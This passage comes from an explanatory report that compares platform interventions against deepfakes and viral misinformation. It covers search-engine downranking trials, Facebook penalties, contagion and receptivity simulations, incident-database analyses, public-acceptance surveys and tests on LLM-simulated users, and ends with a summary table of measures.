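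Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured posts, not views, so the closure of MrDeepfakes may have reduced the audience even as posting rose elsewhere. The site had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and some casual visitors may not have looked further. Smaller sites can also feed material back to larger ones. Research cited by Buntain and Snegovaya found that some extreme creators banned from YouTube kept their videos on the smaller site BitChute, and ordinary Twitter users shared them from there.

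Shrinking a deepfake's audience reduces the harm more when the deepfake is political than when it is intimate. A nude deepfake of a woman posted on 4chan may hurt her more if a few dozen people who know her see it than if thousands of strangers do.

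## Comparing the interventions

Most studies that compare several measures have looked at links, hashtags and written rumours rather than deepfakes. Their results suggest that platforms have to act within hours, and that showing a post to fewer people works better than adding information to it. Both findings need adjusting before they apply to the fake picture of Ruth Haldane taking a bribe.

### Downranking in a search engine

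To downrank a post or a search result, a platform lowers its ranking score. In simplified form:

new score = old score × d

The platform downranks a post by multiplying its score by d, a number it chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose Haldane's picture has a score of 80 in a neighbour's feed and d is 0.25. The new score is 20, so every post with a score between 20 and 80 moves ahead of it. If 60 posts now rank higher and the neighbour stops scrolling after 40, she won't see the picture there. She would probably still find it if she opened the town's community group directly, because few other posts compete with it there. The resident who posted it might not notice the change. Karami points out in *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* that downranking works in the background, while users can see labels and suspensions.

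The clearest experimental evidence on downranking comes from a field trial that researchers ran with the search engine DuckDuckGo in early 2023. It covered 463,024 pages of results for searches about Russia and Ukraine, each with a link to at least one of eleven Russian state-affiliated websites known for publishing false information. DuckDuckGo randomly left each page unchanged or altered it in one of nine ways. Strong downranking moved the websites down by about eight places on average, and weak downranking by about six. Six of the other changes were information panels quoting Wikipedia on the invasion of Ukraine or on Russian censorship, and the last was a row of news headlines.

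| Change to the page | Clicks on the misinformation websites |
|---|---|
| Strong downranking | Fell from 5.84% to 2.90% |
| Weak downranking | Fell by nearly 30% |
| Information panels | No significant change |
| News headlines | No significant change, but 40% more clicks on news |

Downranking worked because people rarely look far down the page. They chose one of the top three results 62% of the time. By contrast, they followed the link in an information panel less than 0.3% of the time.

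Several differences make the trial a poor guide to deepfakes in a feed. DuckDuckGo had a list of the websites in advance, so it could act immediately on every link to them. A platform has no such list for a picture that someone has just made. The trial also measured clicks, which favours downranking over information, because someone who read the panel and then visited a Russian website sceptically would count as a failure. In a feed, people see a fake picture without clicking on anything, so a warning next to it may matter more. The panels were also about the war in general, whereas a label or note is about one post.

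### Downranking on Facebook

Evidence from a real social feed is weaker because outsiders cannot randomly choose which posts a platform downranks. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* (Vincent, Théro and Shabayek, 2022) examines Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders. According to a Facebook employee, a group, page or website that shared two false items within 90 days could lose reach on everything it posted. Facebook extended the penalty to individual users in 2021 (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*).

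The researchers had no view counts, so they measured engagement by adding up likes, shares and comments. Among groups whose administrators had publicly complained about the penalty, the median group's engagement per post was 16% lower in the month after the complaint than in the month before. The researchers also used fact-checkers' ratings to find 138 groups that should have been under the penalty at some point. Engagement per post in these groups was 31% lower when the penalty should have applied than at other times. For websites, engagement per article was 41% or 47% lower, depending on which set of fact-checks the researchers used.

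But total engagement with these groups and websites did not clearly fall because of the policy. The groups' total showed no trend during 2021. The websites' total rose until mid-2020 and then fell, but it did the same on Twitter, which had no such partnership with fact-checkers. One possible reason is that the penalty applied only for limited periods. Administrators could also restore a group's reach by deleting the false post, and the groups kept linking to unreliable websites about as often as before. Similarly, when Facebook removed vaccine misinformation, the number of anti-vaccine posts fell, but engagement with the remaining posts repeatedly returned to its earlier level.

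A penalty for repeat offenders would not affect Haldane's resident, so Facebook would have to downrank that particular picture.

Outside researchers can test new rankings on people who agree to take part. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five changes to real feeds in a sample of 9,386 social media users. Each participant got either one of the changes or, in the control group, an unchanged feed. Four of the changes were meant to reduce political polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. A similar trial could downrank suspected deepfakes and measure how many participants still saw them. It would not show how much less a deepfake would spread if everyone's feed changed, because the participants would be a tiny share of a platform's users.

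### A contagion model of election rumours

Simulations can estimate what happens when a measure affects everyone. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues adapted a model of infectious disease to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading claims from the 2020 US election. They divided the tweets into 454 "events", periods when discussion of a claim rose and fell quickly.

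The model moves forward in steps of five minutes. Each event has a "virality", v, which represents how visible the claim is on Twitter at that moment. In simplified form:

expected posts = exp(α + β × v)

next v = v × decay + log(total followers of everyone who just posted)

The number α is the basic level of discussion, and β describes how strongly visibility leads to new posts. When accounts with many followers post, v rises, which leads to more posts in the next step. The decay reflects the fact that people lose interest or have already seen the claim. The researchers estimated these numbers separately for each event and then reran the events with different measures in place:

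- **Removal** stops all posts about the claim after a set time.
- **A "circuit breaker"** reduces v by a fixed percentage. In practice, a platform might stop recommending posts about the claim.
- **A nudge** is a prompt that makes people think about accuracy before they share. The model represents it by shrinking every poster's audience.
- **A ban** takes particular accounts out of later events.

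| Simulated measure | Reduction in total posts |
|---|---|
| Removal of everything after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removal of everything after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Circuit breaker of 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge of 10% | 26.4% |
| Nudge of 20% | 40.3% |
| Ban on verified accounts after three incidents | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The researchers also simulated Twitter without 1,504 accounts that had disappeared by early 2021. They report a 30% reduction, which is outside their uncertainty range of 10.2% to 22.7%. One of these figures must be wrong, so the effect of the bans is unclear.

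The figures for removal and circuit breakers assume that the platform acts on every false claim. If it removed everything about one claim in five after 30 minutes, the total would fall by only about 19%.

The circuit breaker is also stronger than it looks. Because v is in the exponent, a small cut in v can greatly reduce the expected number of posts. If β × v is 5, for example, reducing v by 10% multiplies the expected posts by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, which is a 39% drop in one step. Fewer posts then mean a lower v in the next step. Showing a post to 10% fewer people would not, by itself, produce this result.

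The modest combination used a circuit breaker on 5% of the content after two hours and removed a fifth of that content after four. It also included a 10% nudge, the existing bans and a three-strikes rule for verified or very large accounts. Even instantly deleting 5% of the content would reduce posts by only about 5%, so the nudge and the bans must account for most of the 53.3% reduction. This result is useful for deepfakes because a platform can nudge users without finding the fakes first. But a reminder about accuracy may not stop people who knowingly share fakes.

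No experiment has tested the simulated effects. The model reproduced the total number of posts well, which supports its description of how claims spread without new measures but does not confirm its predictions of what those measures would do. The model also leaves out re-uploads and other platforms. It simulates removing a rumour by removing everything that matches a set of search terms, but a re-uploaded picture with a new caption might match none of them.

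### Other simulations

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, focused on the people most likely to believe a false story. They tracked 139 popular news articles on Twitter, 37 of which fact-checkers rated false or misleading. They also asked about 90 Americans at a time whether each article was true. For each article, they then calculated:

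receptive users = sum over political groups of (users exposed × share of that group who believed it)

If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives saw an article, and 40% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives believed it, the article would have 50 receptive users.

The average false article reached half of its receptive audience within three hours and 61% within six. The researchers simulated how much different measures would reduce this audience. The table gives the largest average reductions, which were possible only if the measures were applied immediately.

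| Measure | Assumed effect on each user or post | Smaller receptive audience |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps before sharing | 75% fewer retweets | 16.5% |
| Fact-check label | 25% fewer retweets, 17% less belief | 22.4% |
| Light downranking | 25% less likely to appear in a feed | 21.7% |
| Heavy downranking | 75% less likely to appear in a feed | 68.2% |

Extra steps before sharing had little effect even though they cut retweets by three-quarters, partly because accounts with large followings had often posted the article early, so their followers could see it without any retweets. Downranking affects original posts as well as retweets.

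The large reduction is weaker evidence for downranking than it appears, because it mostly reflects the large effect that was assumed. Tokita and colleagues found no published estimates of downranking's effect, so they chose 25% and 75% for ease of comparison. Their findings on delay are more informative. Heavy downranking reduced the receptive audience by at least 60% if it began within an hour, but by 25% or less if it began after ten hours. They also assumed that everyone who follows an account sees its posts, which exaggerates the audience.

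*Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks* also found that timing matters. It simulated measures against the theory that 5G mobile networks were linked to the coronavirus. Fact-checking worked well early on, while deleting tweets had a moderate effect that depended less on timing. Combining the two looked promising. The model followed a hashtag rather than individual people, so it cannot show who believed the theory.

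Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, criticise Bak-Coleman's model for leaving out how a ranking program chooses posts for each user and how users are connected. Their own model, fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, has one stage for what people see and another for whether they retweet it. In this model, switching everyone to a chronological feed spread users' attention over more sources and made separate audiences overlap more. Accuracy prompts and "prebunking", which teaches people about misleading tactics in advance, slightly narrowed users' attention. All three measures reduced retweeting somewhat.

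The Italian study shows that a measure can have side effects on the whole debate that a test of individual posts would miss. It does not show which measure best reduces misinformation, because it counts retweets of posts by politicians and news outlets whether or not the posts are true.

### Counting incidents before and after new rules

Another approach is to check whether reported harm falls after a new rule. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Reports may rise because deepfakes attract more press coverage or because more people use the tools, so the researchers adjusted for both. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake" and roughly measured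 use by the popularity of eight open-source programs on the software site GitHub.

The study then examined 22 events, including new laws, platform rules and international declarations. For each one, it compared the adjusted level of incidents in the three months before with the level in the three months after. It also grouped related events into four waves and compared six-month periods.

The adjusted level fell by a statistically significant 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. It fell by 0.16 after a wave of platform labelling rules in March 2024, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that early action by a platform reduced the risk, while broad international frameworks could not reach the many anonymous people who make deepfakes.

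The evidence for TikTok's success is very weak. From July 2020 to February 2022, the database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each three-month period would contain about one. With so few incidents, much of the change in the adjusted level could come from the Google and GitHub figures. The database also covers deepfakes everywhere, while TikTok's rules apply only to TikTok. The same method found a rise of 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched its Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019. A competition for better detectors is unlikely to have caused an increase in deepfakes, and the drop after TikTok's policy is no better as evidence of cause.

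The result for labels does not show that they failed either, because a labeled post stays online. Journalists can still report it as an incident even if the label persuaded every viewer that the post was fake. Labels may also make deepfakes easier to notice and report.

Reported incidents are also a poor measure of how many people see deepfakes, because a video with 50 million views and one with 500 each count as one incident. Self-driving cars offer a check on how well such reports track real events, because California requires companies to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the database's monthly count of self-driving car incidents. The correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. There are no compulsory reports for deepfakes, so nobody knows whether the database tracks them any better.

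### Views prevented by a late note and an upload match

As before, multiplying coverage, the share of views still to come and the effect makes it easier to compare measures that work in different ways. The inputs below are illustrative. In all three cases, the platform or its users identify one fake in five. Upload matching then recognises 70% of the later copies of those fakes, so its coverage is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The example assumes that half of all views come from later copies.

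| Measure | Coverage | Views still to come | Effect | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note after 18 hours | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Note after 3 hours | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6% |
| Upload match | 14% | 50% | 100% | 7% |

The 60% figure is close to the drop in reposts that Chuai and colleagues measured after a community note appeared. Using it here assumes that views fall as much as reposts do, which is generous because the account's followers can still see the original post.

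The effect of matching depends heavily on how people share the fake. If only 10% of the views came from later copies, matching would prevent 1.4% of them all, less than the late note would. Matching would therefore do little about Haldane's picture while most of her neighbours are looking at the original post.

Coverage also limits how many views a platform can prevent. If it labels, downranks and finally deletes the same fifth of all fakes, it can prevent at most 20% of the views. To prevent more, it has to find more fakes or use measures, such as nudges, that do not depend on finding them.

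The calculation leaves out some of the benefit of acting early. People who don't see a fake can't repost it, which is why a 10% nudge reduced posts by 26% in Bak-Coleman's model. Early viewers may also be easier to mislead. Tokita and colleagues estimated that 43% of people who saw a false article in its first hour were likely to believe it, compared with 38% a day later. However, the calculation also ignores displacement and mistakes, and it is a poor guide to the harm from intimate deepfakes.

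### What the public accepts

People tend to prefer measures that inform them over measures that restrict what they see. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2025) surveyed 1,010 American social media users about ten measures. Each person rated eight of them on five-point scales. Some participants read that platforms would carry out the measures, and others that governments would.

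Labels on false posts and notices to the people who had posted them were among the most popular measures. Participants were less supportive of removing or downranking false posts and of banning repeat offenders, although many thought bans would be fairly effective. The least popular measure by far was a short delay before people could post something they had barely looked at, which platforms could use to slow down sharing without deleting anything. Participants rated the delay the least fair, least effective and most intrusive measure.

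Perceived fairness was the best predictor of support. In a regression that included perceived fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness, fairness had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.30 for effectiveness and −0.07 for intrusiveness. The same people rated the measures on these qualities and reported their support, so some may have called a measure fair because they already liked it. Republicans and men supported the measures less than Democrats and women did, and people generally preferred action by platforms to action by governments.

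The survey covered misinformation in general, and people might be much more willing to accept the removal of a nude deepfake of a private person. It did not cover community notes. Still, the results suggest that labels may be the easiest measure for a platform to introduce, although they have had little effect on sharing in experiments. If fairness drives support, a platform could make stricter measures more acceptable by explaining its decisions and offering appeals.

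### Tests on simulated users

Field trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers first test interventions on simulated users controlled by language models. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 15,000 such users of different ages, genders and education levels, and analysed the 13,835 who took any action. Each read 20 feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and decided what to like, repost, comment on or follow.

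The researchers tried to increase interest in reliable news by adding two or four news posts to each feed, moving two to the top, or making two look as if a celebrity had posted them.

| Feed | Average reactions to news per feed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 |
| Two added at the top | 1.62 |

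To check the method, Li and colleagues compared part of it with an experiment in which real people saw more news on YouTube. They divided the increase in news as a share of people's activity by the increase in news as a share of the feed:

simulated users: 6.55 ÷ 4.93 ≈ 1.33

real people: 16.29 ÷ 11.99 ≈ 1.36

The two results are very close, although one experiment counted reactions such as likes and the other counted videos watched. Adding four posts gave a somewhat lower figure of 1.11.

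The comparison does not cover the most striking result, the effect of moving news to the top. Language models may give extra weight to the beginning of a long text, and the simulated users received each feed as one text. With unchanged feeds, 70% of their reactions went to the first three posts. Real people also favour the top of a feed, but perhaps not to the same degree. Language models also tend to exaggerate more generally. In research cited by Pisani and colleagues, the models predicted the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters, but overestimated the size of the effects.

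Simulated users could help researchers choose which warning or ranking rule to test on people, at little cost and without exposing anyone to harmful material. This system could not test deepfakes, however, because it used a text-only model and excluded posts with images. A newer version could use a model that processes images, but that model might detect fakes that people miss and miss others that people would recognise. Researchers would first have to check that it misses the same fakes as people do.

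### All measures side by side

The table shows the main results for each intervention. The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of posts and use different units.

| Measure | Coverage | Delay | Effect | Main failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI tools | Tools whose makers comply | None, as they act before posting | Unclear; Grok's output fell after X's limits, but interest may also have faded | Open models and websites that ignore the law | Weak; the EU ban began in December 2026 |
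| File matching | Known fakes; about half of altered copies in one strict test | Almost none for later copies, long for the original | Can block a copy completely | New fakes and cropped copies | Good in the laboratory, little from platforms |
| Face matching | People who enrol or whom the platform selects | Almost none | Unknown | Also finds genuine pictures | Weak |
| Classifiers | 42% to 70% of AI images from X, depending on the system | Seconds, if run on every upload | None without a further measure | False alarms and new generators | Good for accuracy in tests, none for platforms' own systems |
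| Tags in the original photo | Photos tagged in advance | Almost none | Unknown on real platforms | Innocent copies and newer generators | Laboratory only |
| Marks from AI tools | Platforms labelled 61% of new test uploads | Almost none | That of the resulting label | Lost marks, and tools that add none | Moderate; several small audits |
| Labels | 33% of deepfakes found in searches | None to several months | Belief down by 0.14 to 0.34 SD in one study; little effect on sharing | Also lower belief in true claims | Good in surveys, weak in real feeds |
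| Community notes | About 29% of AI videos with a proposed note | Median of 18 hours | 62% fewer later reposts | Arrive late or never | Moderate; large studies without random assignment |
| Professional fact-checks | Probably a small share | Hours or days | Similar to notes for belief | Too few fact-checkers | Moderate for belief, weak for spread |
| Downranking | Posts that someone has identified | Depends on how fast someone identifies them | Half as many clicks in search; 16% to 47% less engagement on Facebook | Total engagement may not fall | Strong in search, moderate in feeds, none for deepfakes |
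| Removal after a report | Reported posts, often only some of them | 20 hours on average for copyright reports in one test; a legal limit of 48 hours for intimate images in the US | Ends all further views of that post | Ignored reports and surviving copies | Weak; one small audit of X |
| Account sanctions | Posters whom the platform catches | After at least one fake | Banned accounts stop posting; the effect on the total is unclear | Other accounts take over | Moderate for misinformation, weak for deepfakes |
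| Closure of a site | One site and its users | Seven years for MrDeepfakes | No fall in posting on three other sites | Activity elsewhere | Weak on cause; one study of posts, not views |
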